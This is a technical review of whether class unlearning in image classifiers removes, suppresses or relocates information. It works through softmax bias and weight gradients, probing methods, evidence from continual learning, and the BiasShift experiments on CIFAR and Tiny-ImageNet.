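# Whether machine unlearning removes information or moves it to other parameters, and how to measure this

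## Class unlearning and the places where information can sit

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to delete their data, but a company that deletes a photograph from its servers may still use a model trained on it. Researchers also use unlearning to undo the effect of mislabelled, outdated or poisoned examples. Training a new model without the data would remove its influence, but repeating this for every request is too expensive for a large network, so most methods edit the existing model.

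In class unlearning, the data to forget are one or more whole classes. For example, a classifier that labels cats, dogs and trucks should stop recognising cats but still recognise dogs and trucks. Researchers usually score the result by forget accuracy, the share of forgotten-class images that the model still labels correctly, and retain accuracy, the same share for the classes it should keep. Neither measures whether information about the forgotten class remains inside the network. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) illustrate this problem in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* with a digit recogniser that returns a score for every digit except 9. It labels every image of a 9 as some other digit, but it may still hold information about 9s and suppress it only in the output.

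### From image to label

A classifier has two parts. The shared layers, or feature extractor, turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the feature vector, which serves for every class. The classification head is the last layer. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one bias term $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes from them the class's score, or logit:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

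The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The model's label is the class with the highest probability.

The weights of the shared layers determine whether cat images get features that distinguish them from other images. The vector $w_{cat}$ determines which features count in favour of the label "cat". The bias term is a single number, the same for every image, so it can make the label more or less common but cannot hold information about what cats look like. An unusual bias value can, however, reveal that somebody suppressed the class.

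A class can vanish from a network's output while the features stay the same. Suppose a network has three classes (cat, dog, truck) and three features, the third of which is 0 for every image. A cat photo has the features (3, 1, 0) and a dog photo (1, 3, 0). The head has the weights (2, 0, 0) for cat, (1, 1, 0) for dog and (−1, 0, 0) for truck, and every bias is 0. The cat photo gets the logits 6, 4 and −3, which softmax turns into 88% cat and 12% dog.

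Subtracting 10 from the cat bias changes the cat photo's logits to −4, 4 and −3. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.03%, and the model labels the photo a dog. The dog photo's probability of "dog" rises from 88% to 99%, because the probability of "cat" is now close to zero. On these two photos, forget accuracy has dropped from 100% to 0% and retain accuracy has stayed at 100%. The features are still (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), so a new classifier fitted to them can separate the cat from the dog by checking whether the first number exceeds the second. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same edit to real networks in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* and found that it passes the usual accuracy tests.

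### The retrained model as reference

Researchers usually judge unlearning against a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The original model correctly labelled about 94% of test images, both in the class to be forgotten and in the others. The retrained model reached 94.74% on the retained classes and 0.00% on the missing one, since no training image had carried that label. The target for forget accuracy, which is accuracy on the forgotten class, is therefore zero when a whole class is unlearned.

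Failure on the forgotten data is the target for only some kinds of unlearning. If someone withdraws a hundred cat photos and thousands of others remain, a model retrained without the hundred will still label most of them correctly. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that an unlearned model that fails on all of them reveals which images it had to forget.

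The same authors collect two objections to using the retrained model as the standard for comparison. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that any information has been removed. Second, retraining with different settings produces different models, so an unlearning method may score worse for failing to match one particular retrained model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second objection by retraining several models with different random seeds and comparing against the full range of results. Retrained models also contain information about the missing class, since *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) found that a new classifier trained on their features still recognises it.

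Papers also differ in what they mean by retraining. In *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), "Retrain" starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large general image collection, and only the later training leaves out the class. This makes it a weaker reference than a model trained from scratch.

### Seven methods

Seven ways of editing the original model recur in the experiments on where forgetting takes place.

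- Retain-only fine-tuning continues the training on the retained classes alone.
- NegGrad+, a baseline that Kurmanji and colleagues proposed, trains on all the data but reverses the gradient for the forgotten class, so that each step there raises the error.
- Random labelling gives each forgotten-class image a wrong label picked at random and trains the model on those.
- SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, combines random labelling with training on the retained data, and updates only the weights for which the loss on the forgotten data has a large gradient, by default the half above the median.
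- SCRUB, also from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's output probabilities on retained images and to diverge from them on forgotten ones.
- UNSIR, from Tarun and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, constructs noise that maximises the model's error on the class, trains on that noise to do damage, and then repairs the model with retained data.
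- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), from Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, involves no further training: it shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forgotten data than to the training data as a whole.

SSD measures each parameter's importance with the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's output is to that parameter. If $I_f$ is a parameter's importance for the forgotten data and $I$ its importance for all the data, SSD multiplies the parameter by $\min(\lambda I / I_f, 1)$ when $I_f > \alpha I$. The constant $\alpha$ controls how many parameters SSD selects, and $\lambda$ controls how much it shrinks them.

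The other six methods train the model by minimising losses that depend only on its outputs and have no term for $\phi(x)$. Changing the head to block the class can therefore satisfy such a loss as well as changing the shared layers can, and nothing in the design of these methods favours the deeper change.

### Four outcomes

Once forget accuracy has reached zero, four different things may have happened.

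Removal means that no layer distinguishes the forgotten class better than the same layer of a model retrained without that class. Jang and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call deletion, requiring that class-specific representations be gone from every layer. A retrained model may fail that test, so the comparison with retraining is the more workable definition. Foster and colleagues would require less. They argue that a parameter that matters as much to the retained data as to the forgotten data encodes something general, and that keeping it is harmless. For example, a model may still detect that a picture shows a person, provided it no longer identifies Jane Smith. This argument is plausible for individuals but weaker for a whole class, because the general features may be enough to pick the class out again.

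Suppression leaves information where it was but stops it from showing in the output. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, write that suppression and removal "are not the same phenomenon". Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish shallow unlearning, judged at the output, from deep unlearning, judged at the features. The clearest example is a toy model in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), where an encoder compresses a list of features into a smaller hidden vector and a decoder reconstructs them. The experiment holds the encoder fixed and trains only the decoder and its bias until one feature disappears from the output. The hidden vector loses no information, because the encoder that produces it has not changed. The model also suggests why removal is hard. When two features share a direction in the hidden vector, a linear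 edit that removes one also removes the other.

Relocation means that information which some parameters used to carry comes to be carried by others. A shift of the forgetting effect concerns the block and not the information. The change that keeps the class out of the output lies in different parameters, for instance in the head's weights and not in its bias, and this leaves open where the information is. A shift can therefore go together with suppression, and in the cat example it does:

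| What happened | Features of cat photo | Features of dog photo | Cat weights | Cat bias | Cat photo's logits for cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 and 4 |
| Suppression through the bias | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | −10 | −4 and 4 |
| Suppression, with the forgetting effect shifted to the weights | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 0 | −6 and 4 |
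| Relocation to the third feature | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 and 4 |
| Removal | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 and 4 |

All the edited models label the cat photo a dog. Relocation and removal produce identical outputs, because the head multiplies the third feature by zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any model, one can build a second that gives the same outputs on every input but whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the original model, connected to the output by zero weights. So no score computed from outputs can establish removal, whether it is forget accuracy, the distance to a retrained model's outputs, or a membership inference attack, which queries a model to find out whether an example was in its training data. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that any unlearning method in use produces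 them. Finding out whether one does requires measurements inside the network.

The word "redistribution" blurs the difference between relocation and a shift of the forgetting effect. Zheng and colleagues propose two training methods for "parameter redistribution". They aim to stop unlearning from depending on an extremely low bias, which an attacker could use to identify the forgotten class, and to make it work more through the head's weight vectors. Both methods freeze the feature extractor, so the shared layers keep whatever information they held about the class. The methods therefore shift the forgetting effect to other parameters, but the effect is still suppression. The paper also describes "redistributing the learned influence of forgotten classes", which sounds like relocation, but none of its experiments tests for that.

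### Telling the outcomes apart

The basic tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of the unlearned model. If it recognises the forgotten class no better than probes on retrained models do, the result is consistent with removal. If it does much better, the information is still there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a score far below those of the retrained models is also suspicious, because the method has then erased more than retraining would and the gap is detectable. They report results for every layer, because a method could leave information in a layer that nobody probed. Linear probes also miss information that the features encode non-linearly, so *Hidden not Deleted* uses both linear and non-linear probes.

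A high probe score does not distinguish suppression from relocation, but putting the original head back on the unlearned model's features helps. In both suppressed versions of the cat network, the original head labels the cat photo correctly again because the features it relies on are in their old places. After relocation, it still labels the photo "dog", but a newly trained probe can detect the cat from the third feature. After removal, both the head and the probe fail. The test is less conclusive in a real network, because further training can shift all the features slightly and reduce the original head's accuracy even if no particular piece of information has moved.

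Tracing which features carry the class information gives stronger evidence. Jang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, they silenced the 20 features most specific to the class "bird" at the eighth layer. Accuracy on birds fell by 95 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by 0.1 points. To demonstrate relocation, one would silence the matching features in the unlearned model and train a probe on the remaining activity. If the probe could still detect birds, but a probe on the original model could not after the same treatment, this would show that other features now carried the information. The test on the original model is needed to rule out a spare copy that existed before unlearning. The features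 need to be matched between the models because unlearning may merely reorder them.

Jang and colleagues ran a different experiment, overwriting these features in the unlearned model with amplified values from the original. If the model then labelled birds correctly again, they counted the class as suppressed. A recovery shows that the later layers still convert those features into the label "bird", but not that the unlearned model still produces the features by itself. A failure is also ambiguous. If the class was blocked only in the head, the features never changed, so overwriting them with the original's values alters nothing and the class stays blocked.

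A shift of the forgetting effect to other parameters is the easiest outcome to detect, because it involves only the parameters that block the class. The experimenter restores the forgotten class's original bias and changes nothing else. If the model predicts the class again, the bias was blocking it. If the model does so only after the experimenter restores the original weight vector, the effect was in the weights.

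## What training without a class does to its bias and weights

Retraining from scratch and retain-only fine-tuning both train a network without images of the forgotten class. Every training step still changes that class's bias and weight vector, because softmax divides a fixed total probability among all classes. The gradient of the training loss determines the direction and size of these changes.

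### The gradient of the loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising the logit $z_k$ increases the second term at the rate $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. It changes the first term only if $k$ is the correct class, and then at the rate −1. Together:

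$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1[k = y]$$

Here $1[k = y]$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Since $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, a unit of bias adds one unit to the logit, and a unit of any weight adds as much as the feature it multiplies. The chain rule then gives the two gradients on which Zheng and colleagues base their analysis:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - 1[k = y] \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - 1[k = y])\,\phi(x)$$

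Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a learning rate $\eta$. In the three-class network from the previous section, the dog photo has logits of 2, 4 and −1 for cat, dog and truck, which softmax converts to probabilities of 12%, 88% and 0.6%. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on this photo raises the dog bias by 0.012, lowers the cat bias by almost as much, and hardly changes the truck bias.

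### Why the bias of an absent class keeps falling

The bias of a retained class rises on images of that class and falls on all others. Averaged over the training data, its gradient is the mean probability that the model gives the class, minus the share of images that belong to it. The two cancel once the model predicts the class as often as it occurs. An absent class $c$ has a share of zero, and a softmax probability never quite reaches zero, so the bias falls at every step:

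$$b_c \leftarrow b_c - \eta\, p_c$$

For a batch of images, $p_c$ is the average over the batch. *MAP* (2024), a paper on training across many users' devices, describes the same asymmetry for the weight vectors, where other classes' features push a missing class's vector away and nothing pulls it back.

The fall slows because it reduces $p_c$, which sets the size of the next step. Suppose the head of the toy network trains on the dog photo alone, with the shared layers fixed and a learning rate of 0.1. The cat bias takes about 30 steps to fall by the first 0.1, about 310 to fall by the next 0.1 and about 4,200 to fall by the third. Zheng and colleagues use this slowdown in one of their two redistribution methods. That method starts by training briefly on the forgotten class, with the gradient of that class's bias reversed, to disrupt the model's predictions for the class. They argue that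 $p_c$ is then usually small by the time training on the retained classes begins, which limits any further fall in the bias.

The same reasoning suggests that retraining should lower the bias more than fine-tuning does, although Zheng and colleagues do not derive this. A new network with ten classes starts by giving each a probability of about 10%, whereas a trained one already gives "cat" a low probability on most pictures of trucks. In their bias scores for CIFAR-10, the gap between the forgotten class and the average retained class is about 0.16 after retraining and 0.07 after fine-tuning, which fits the prediction.

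### Whether the weights fall too

Zheng and colleagues argue that the bias offers a more direct way to suppress a class than the weights do, because the weight gradient contains $\phi(x)$ and so "does not have a globally fixed sign". The statement about the sign is correct for features that can be positive or negative, but their experiments use ResNet-18, whose features are never negative.

*CIFS* (2021) describes the architecture as one convolutional layer, eight residual blocks and one linear layer, the head. The network produces the features by averaging each channel of the last block's output over the whole image. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) points out that in the usual architectures the features have passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their averages therefore cannot be negative, so for an absent class every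 coordinate of the gradient $p_c\,\phi(x)$ is zero or positive. Each step lowers the class's weights for active features and leaves the others unchanged, so under these conditions none of its weights ever rises.

Two earlier papers on privacy attacks depend on this conclusion, though Zheng and colleagues do not draw it. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that with non-negative features, the gradient of the head weights is negative for the correct class and positive for all others. The gradient from a single training image therefore reveals its label, and the paper's method recovered labels without error on three image datasets. *Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) applied the rule to federated learning, in which users train a shared model on their own data and send the updated weights to a server. It proved that if a user has no images of a class, none of that class's weights in the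 last layer can rise. (The proof omits a positive factor from its derivatives, which does not affect the sign.) The attack marks a class as missing when none of its weights has risen. It identified every missing class correctly on five image datasets, even for users who lacked nine classes out of ten.

Features that can be negative need a different argument. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied a word that never occurs in the training text, using a softmax head without bias terms and holding everything fixed except the word's weight vector. If some direction has a negative dot product with every feature vector in the data, moving the weight vector in that direction lowers the word's logit on every training example, and the loss keeps falling however far the vector moves. They prove that such a direction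 exists exactly when no weighted average of the feature vectors equals zero.

Zheng and colleagues do not spell out two consequences. If no feature is ever negative and no image has only zeros, the weight direction with −1 in every coordinate always suppresses the absent class. A head with biases can also always suppress an absent class by lowering its bias, whatever the other features look like, because a bias acts like an extra feature that equals 1 for every image. The contrast that Zheng and colleagues draw therefore matters most for networks whose features are spread around zero, where the weight updates from different images partly cancel while the bias updates add up.

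Many networks fall between these cases because their GELU or SiLU activations let small negative values through. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found that the weights of a five-layer network drifted downwards early in training with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, although less with the last two. The drift appeared even on random data, but not in the first layer, whose inputs had not passed through an activation function. These experiments examined the whole network rather than the effect of a missing class, so they are only indirect evidence that mostly positive inputs are enough to give weight updates a prevailing sign.

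A weight vector can grow longer even as its weights fall. In the toy network, the cat's weight vector starts at (2, 0, 0), with length 2. Each step on the dog photo subtracts a small multiple of (1, 3, 0). Once these multiples add up to 0.5, the vector is (1.5, −1.5, 0), with length 2.12, but its contribution to the cat photo's logit has dropped from 6 to 3. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness* explains that large negative weights add to a vector's length but do not help its class to a high logit. Comparing weight lengths before and after unlearning can therefore miss the suppression.

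### How much of the fall is due to the bias

Suppose the network takes one step on a retained image $x$. The absent class's bias falls by $\eta\,p_c(x)$ and its weight vector by $\eta\,p_c(x)\,\phi(x)$. On another image $x'$, such as a picture of the forgotten class, the class's logit then changes by

$$\Delta z_c(x') = -\eta\,p_c(x)\,\big(\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') + 1\big)$$

In $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') + 1$, the dot product comes from the weights and the 1 from the bias, so the bias accounts for a share of $1/(\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') + 1)$. Zheng and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their gradients if the shared layers stay fixed. It is a special case of the framework in Ren's 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which studies how training on one example changes a model's output on another. In that framework, the effect depends on how similar the gradients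 for the two examples are. For the head, those gradients are the two feature vectors with a 1 appended for the bias, and their dot product is $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') + 1$. If the shared layers train too, they add a term that may be positive or negative.

For the toy network's dog and cat photos, the dot product is 6, so the weights account for six sevenths of the fall in the cat photo's "cat" logit and the bias for one seventh. After about 70 steps on the dog photo alone, the network labels the cat photo a dog, even though the features have not changed. After about 340 steps, the cat photo's "cat" logit has fallen from 6 to 4.6, and only 0.2 of this fall comes from the bias. Its "dog" logit has risen to 5.6, so putting the old cat bias back would not restore the label.

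ResNet-18 has 512 features. The following figures are illustrations and not measurements:

- If every feature equals 0.5 on both images, the dot product is 512 × 0.25 = 128, and the bias accounts for 1/129 of the change, or 0.8%.
- If every feature equals 0.05, the dot product is 1.28, and the share of the bias is 1/2.28, or 44%.

Theory therefore predicts that both the bias and the weights of an absent class will fall, and that the size of the features determines which fall dominates. That size cannot be inferred from the model's outputs, because multiplying all features by ten and dividing all head weights by ten leaves every logit unchanged but makes the dot products between features a hundred times larger. Two networks with identical predictions can thus differ widely in how much they rely on the bias when they next train without a class.

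If two images have no active features in common, the dot product of $x$ and $x'$ is zero however large their features are, and the whole change comes from the bias. The weights therefore suppress the forgotten class most on images that resemble the retained classes, while the bias suppresses it equally on all images.

Strong weight updates also slow the bias's decline, because they lower $p_c$ sooner. If the toy network trained only its biases, the cat bias would fall by 0.3 in about 34 steps. When the weights train too, the same drop takes more than 4,500 steps. The weights can therefore strongly suppress a class even when the gap in the biases is small.

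### Optimisers and weight decay

Zheng and colleagues limit their analysis to plain gradient descent. They warn that the make-up of the batches, the optimiser, weight decay and other regularisation may alter how the bias changes. The make-up of the batches matters least, because an average of positive gradients is still positive. Momentum adds a fraction of earlier updates to each new one. If it starts from zero, it does not reverse the bias's direction either, because all the updates for an absent class point the same way.

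Adam, a widely used optimiser, has a larger effect. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) starts from the fact that the terms $p_k - 1[k = y]$ sum to zero over all classes. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore leaves the average of the head's weight vectors unchanged, along with the average of its biases. If one class in ten is absent and its bias falls by 0.09, the other nine must rise by 0.01 on average. Adam breaks this balance because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that in language models this enlarges the updates for rare words relative to those for common ones.

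Adam's update rule implies two further effects on an absent class, which is the extreme case of a rare one. Its first step moves every parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient, unless the gradient is negligible. So the bias of an absent class falls by roughly $\eta$ at the first step whether $p_c$ is 10% or 0.01%, and the slowdown begins only later. The same step lowers each active weight by about $\eta$, so the sum of the active features replaces the dot product in the formula. The bias's share of the forgetting effect drops from 0.8% to 0.4% in one illustration and from 44% to 4% in the other. Adam should therefore shift the effect towards the weights, especially where the features are small.

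Weight decay shrinks every parameter it applies to towards zero by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its value at each step. It speeds up the fall of a positive bias and slows that of a negative one, until decay and the gradient balance at $b_c = -p_c/\lambda$. With a common setting of $\lambda = 0.0005$ and an average $p_c$ of 0.01%, the bias settles at −0.2. Only weight decay erases the class's original weight vector, because the cross-entropy gradient just subtracts multiples of other images' features from it. At a learning rate of 0.01, 2,000 steps of decay leave 99% of the original vector in place, so a short fine-tuning run removes almost none of it and mostly adds new terms that obscure it.

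### Evidence from continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns its classes in stages. Unless it stores old images, the earlier classes are absent from later stages, just as the forgotten class is absent from retain-only fine-tuning. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the head of a network trained on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. After training, the two most recent classes stood out from the other eight in both the length of their weight vectors and their biases. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap came from the old classes' values falling and how much from the new classes' values rising, but it confirms that training without a class affects both parts of the head. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern when a few old images remain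 in the data, with the old classes having lower average weights and lower logits.

*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports the effect of blocking these updates by freezing the head weights of every class missing from the current data. The network lost much of its preference for recent classes and distinguished the earlier classes much better, so the downward push on absent classes was a cause of the forgetting. A similar test for unlearning would freeze the forgotten class's weights and bias during retain-only fine-tuning. If forget accuracy then stayed high, most of the forgetting in the ordinary procedure would have come from the updates to those parameters.

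## Experiments that change only the bias

Experiments that change only a class's bias can test three claims. The weakest is that lowering the bias is enough to make a network appear to have forgotten the class. A stronger claim is that real unlearning methods work this way. The third is that restoring the original bias brings the class back. Zheng and colleagues established the weakest claim with an edit they call BiasShift. The evidence on the other two is thinner, and some of it comes from older work on other problems.

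### A digit the network never saw

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, studied distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). They trained the teacher on all ten digits, using the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. They then trained a student without any images of a 3. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, mainly because its bias for 3 was much too low. When they raised that bias by 3.5, the errors fell to 109, with 14 on threes. The student therefore recognised 98.6% of the test threes, although it had never seen a 3 in training.

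The student had already recognised 87% of the threes before the correction, so this was not a case of complete forgetting. The correction also raised the number of errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95, because the higher bias made the student mistake a few of them for threes.

In a more extreme run, the student was trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but this fell to 13.2% when Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. A network trained on the plain labels of two digits would have got about 80% wrong, because nothing in its training would have led it to choose the other eight.

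The student could do this because it learned from soft targets, the teacher's probabilities for all ten digits. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten 2s. For the first, the teacher rates a 3 as a thousand times more likely than a 7 ($10^{-6}$ against $10^{-9}$), and for the second it is the other way round. These probabilities contain information about what a 3 looks like, even though none of the images shows a 3. To give such small probabilities more influence on training, distillation divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 20$, which the paper uses for its main test, a class with a probability of $10^{-6}$ gets half the probability of the correct class, and one with $10^{-9}$ gets about a third.

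Soft targets also change the gradient. The gradient for the logit of class $k$ is proportional to $p_k - t_k$, where $p_k$ is the student's probability and $t_k$ is the target, here the teacher's probability. With hard labels, $t_k$ is zero for an absent class such as "3", so its bias can only fall. With soft targets, the bias rises whenever the student gives the class less probability than the teacher does, and the weight vector moves towards the features of images to which the teacher assigns a relatively high probability of "3". The bias still ends up too low, because the teacher gives "3" less probability on images of other digits than it would on a full set that included threes.

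The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model retrained on hard labels, which gets no information about the missing class from a teacher. It is more relevant to unlearning methods that use the original model as a teacher, such as SCRUB, because the original's probabilities on retained images also contain information about the forgotten class. Hatami and colleagues tested another method of this kind in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. It matches the original's outputs on retained images and pushes those on forgotten images towards equal probabilities. In a five-layer convolutional network, it left forget accuracy at 87.67% on MNIST and 35.50% on CIFAR-10. The soft targets may be one reason accuracy stayed this high, but too weak a push on the forgotten images would have the same effect.

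### Correcting a preference for new classes

Researchers met the same problem in class-incremental learning, the form of continual learning in which one head must tell all the classes apart. The network tends to label images of old classes as new ones. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) confirms that the latest classes have both higher biases and longer weight vectors. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between a class's weight vector and the feature vector, the logit is

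$$z_k(x) = \|w_k\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

so a head can favour a class through its bias, through the length of its weight vector or through that vector's direction. The corrections that researchers proposed differ in which of these they change.

Javed and Shafait (2018), in *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, pointed out that Hinton and colleagues had found the right bias by searching on the test set, which nobody can do in practice. Their alternative, threshold moving, adds up the training targets for each class and multiplies the class's predicted probability by a factor that is larger the smaller this sum is. Multiplying a probability by $s$ affects the label exactly as adding $\ln s$ to the bias would, so threshold moving changes only the bias. (The 3.5 in the missing-digit experiment corresponds to a factor of 33.)

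Javed and Shafait repeated that experiment with several digits missing at once. The student's accuracy dropped as they removed more digits, and the correction recovered most of the loss. With five digits missing and a temperature of 2, the corrected student labelled the missing digits almost perfectly and did no worse on the other five. At a temperature of 5, the student needed less correction because the softer targets gave the missing digits more probability.

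Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, replaced the logit $z$ of every new class with $\alpha z + \beta$, and fitted the two numbers on a small set of held-out images. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, adding 20 of its 100 classes at a time and keeping 2,000 images of old classes. The correction raised the final accuracy from 40.34% to 56.69%. Retraining the whole head on all the original data, with the shared layers frozen, gave 60.93%, so the correction achieved about four fifths of the gain from retraining. A network trained on all the classes together was still more accurate, and Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the shared layers. Because $\alpha$ also rescales the weights, their result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the bias.

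*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* shows that a head can also suppress a class through its weights. The paper's networks had no bias terms in the head, yet their predictions still skewed toward new classes, whose weight vectors were much longer than those of old classes. On the same split of CIFAR-100, shrinking the new vectors to the average length of the old ones raised final accuracy from 42.9% to 59.2%. Restoring the bias terms made only a slight difference. A suppressed class is therefore not in itself evidence of a low bias.

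More recently, researchers have used such corrections for diagnosis. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Their method stores 500 old images with the logits the network gave them at the time, and trains the network to keep reproducing those logits. After training, Deng and colleagues added the same number to the logit of every class from the latest stage, chosen so that the network predicted these classes as often as they occur. This cannot change which of the latest classes scores highest, or which of the older ones does, so it can only correct confusions between the two groups.

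They then damaged the stored logits in two ways. Dropping the logits of classes that the network had learned only after storing the image lowered accuracy by 14.9 percentage points, but by only 1.8 points after the correction. Swapping logits among the classes that the network already knew lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and still by 4.0 after the correction. Dropping logits had mostly created a preference for recent classes, while swapping them had caused confusions that this correction could not repair. Before the correction, the accuracy loss from dropping logits was more than three times as large as the loss from swapping them, even though it was easier to reverse.

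All these networks were trained with stored images or a teacher's outputs that kept the old classes in training, which pushed the shared layers to keep distinguishing them. Retain-only fine-tuning does not do this. The corrections show that a network can seem to have lost a class when the problem is mostly in its head, but they do not show how often this happens in unlearning.

### BiasShift

Zheng and colleagues applied the opposite edit to networks that recognised every class. BiasShift subtracts a constant $\beta$ from the bias of each forgotten class and leaves everything else alone:

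$$b_c \leftarrow b_c - \beta$$

They tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. In each they removed either one class or three. Accuracies are percentages of test images:

| Dataset | Forgotten classes | Constant $\beta$ | Retain accuracy, original | Retain accuracy, BiasShift | Retain accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, original | Forget accuracy, BiasShift | Seconds |
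|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15 | 95.53 | 96.14 | 95.67 | 93.20 | 0.00 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 15 | 96.20 | 97.21 | 97.22 | 92.70 | 0.00 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 25 | 76.49 | 76.56 | 77.18 | 76.00 | 0.00 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 20 | 77.41 | 77.73 | 78.01 | 70.33 | 0.00 | 0.016 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 10 | 65.18 | 65.26 | 66.36 | 52.00 | 0.00 | 0.027 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 15 | 65.06 | 65.42 | 66.73 | 52.66 | 0.00 | 0.030 |

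The paper contains two inconsistencies. It gives the original accuracies for three classes of CIFAR-100 as 76.00% and 77.41% in one place and as 77.41% and 70.33% in another. This report uses the second pair, which looks right because the first seems to be off by one column. The constants for Tiny-ImageNet are also doubtful, because the paper's bias scores for those runs imply a shift of about 25. Neither problem affects the main result.

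That result was to be expected from the arithmetic. For a single forgotten class $c$, define the margin of an image as the lead of that class over its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x)$$

BiasShift reduces every margin by $\beta$. Forget accuracy is then the share of forgotten-class images whose original margin was larger than $\beta$, so a large enough $\beta$ always brings it to zero. Retain accuracy cannot fall, because an image that the model correctly labels as a dog keeps that label when the score for "cat" drops. It usually rises a little, because some dogs that the model had mistaken for cats now get the right label.

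In five of the six settings, BiasShift had higher retain accuracy than all seven standard methods that Zheng and colleagues tested. The exception was one class of Tiny-ImageNet, where random labelling and SalUn were ahead by 0.06 and 0.25 points. On one class of CIFAR-10, BiasShift also beat retraining by 0.47 points. Retraining took 1,972 seconds in that setting, fine-tuning took 204, and BiasShift took 0.018. The time for BiasShift covers only the change to the bias in a model already in memory, not the choice of a constant, but the difference would still be very large if it covered both. A benchmark that scores accuracy and speed would therefore rank BiasShift, which removes no information, above most methods designed to remove it.

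Zheng and colleagues do not recommend BiasShift as an unlearning method, because the extreme bias reveals which class was forgotten and the features are unchanged.

Hatami and colleagues ran a similar sweep on their five-layer network, lowering the bias for CIFAR-10's frog class in steps. They report in the supplement that a shift of 5.5 left forget accuracy at about 19% and retain accuracy at about 90%. This means that, before the shift, the frog logit exceeded every other logit by more than 5.5 on roughly a fifth of the frog images. They also tested logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity whenever the model runs and is equivalent to BiasShift with an infinite constant. When they masked single classes of CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was higher than the retrained model's in all three architectures they tried (86.82% against 85.96% in ResNet-18, for example).

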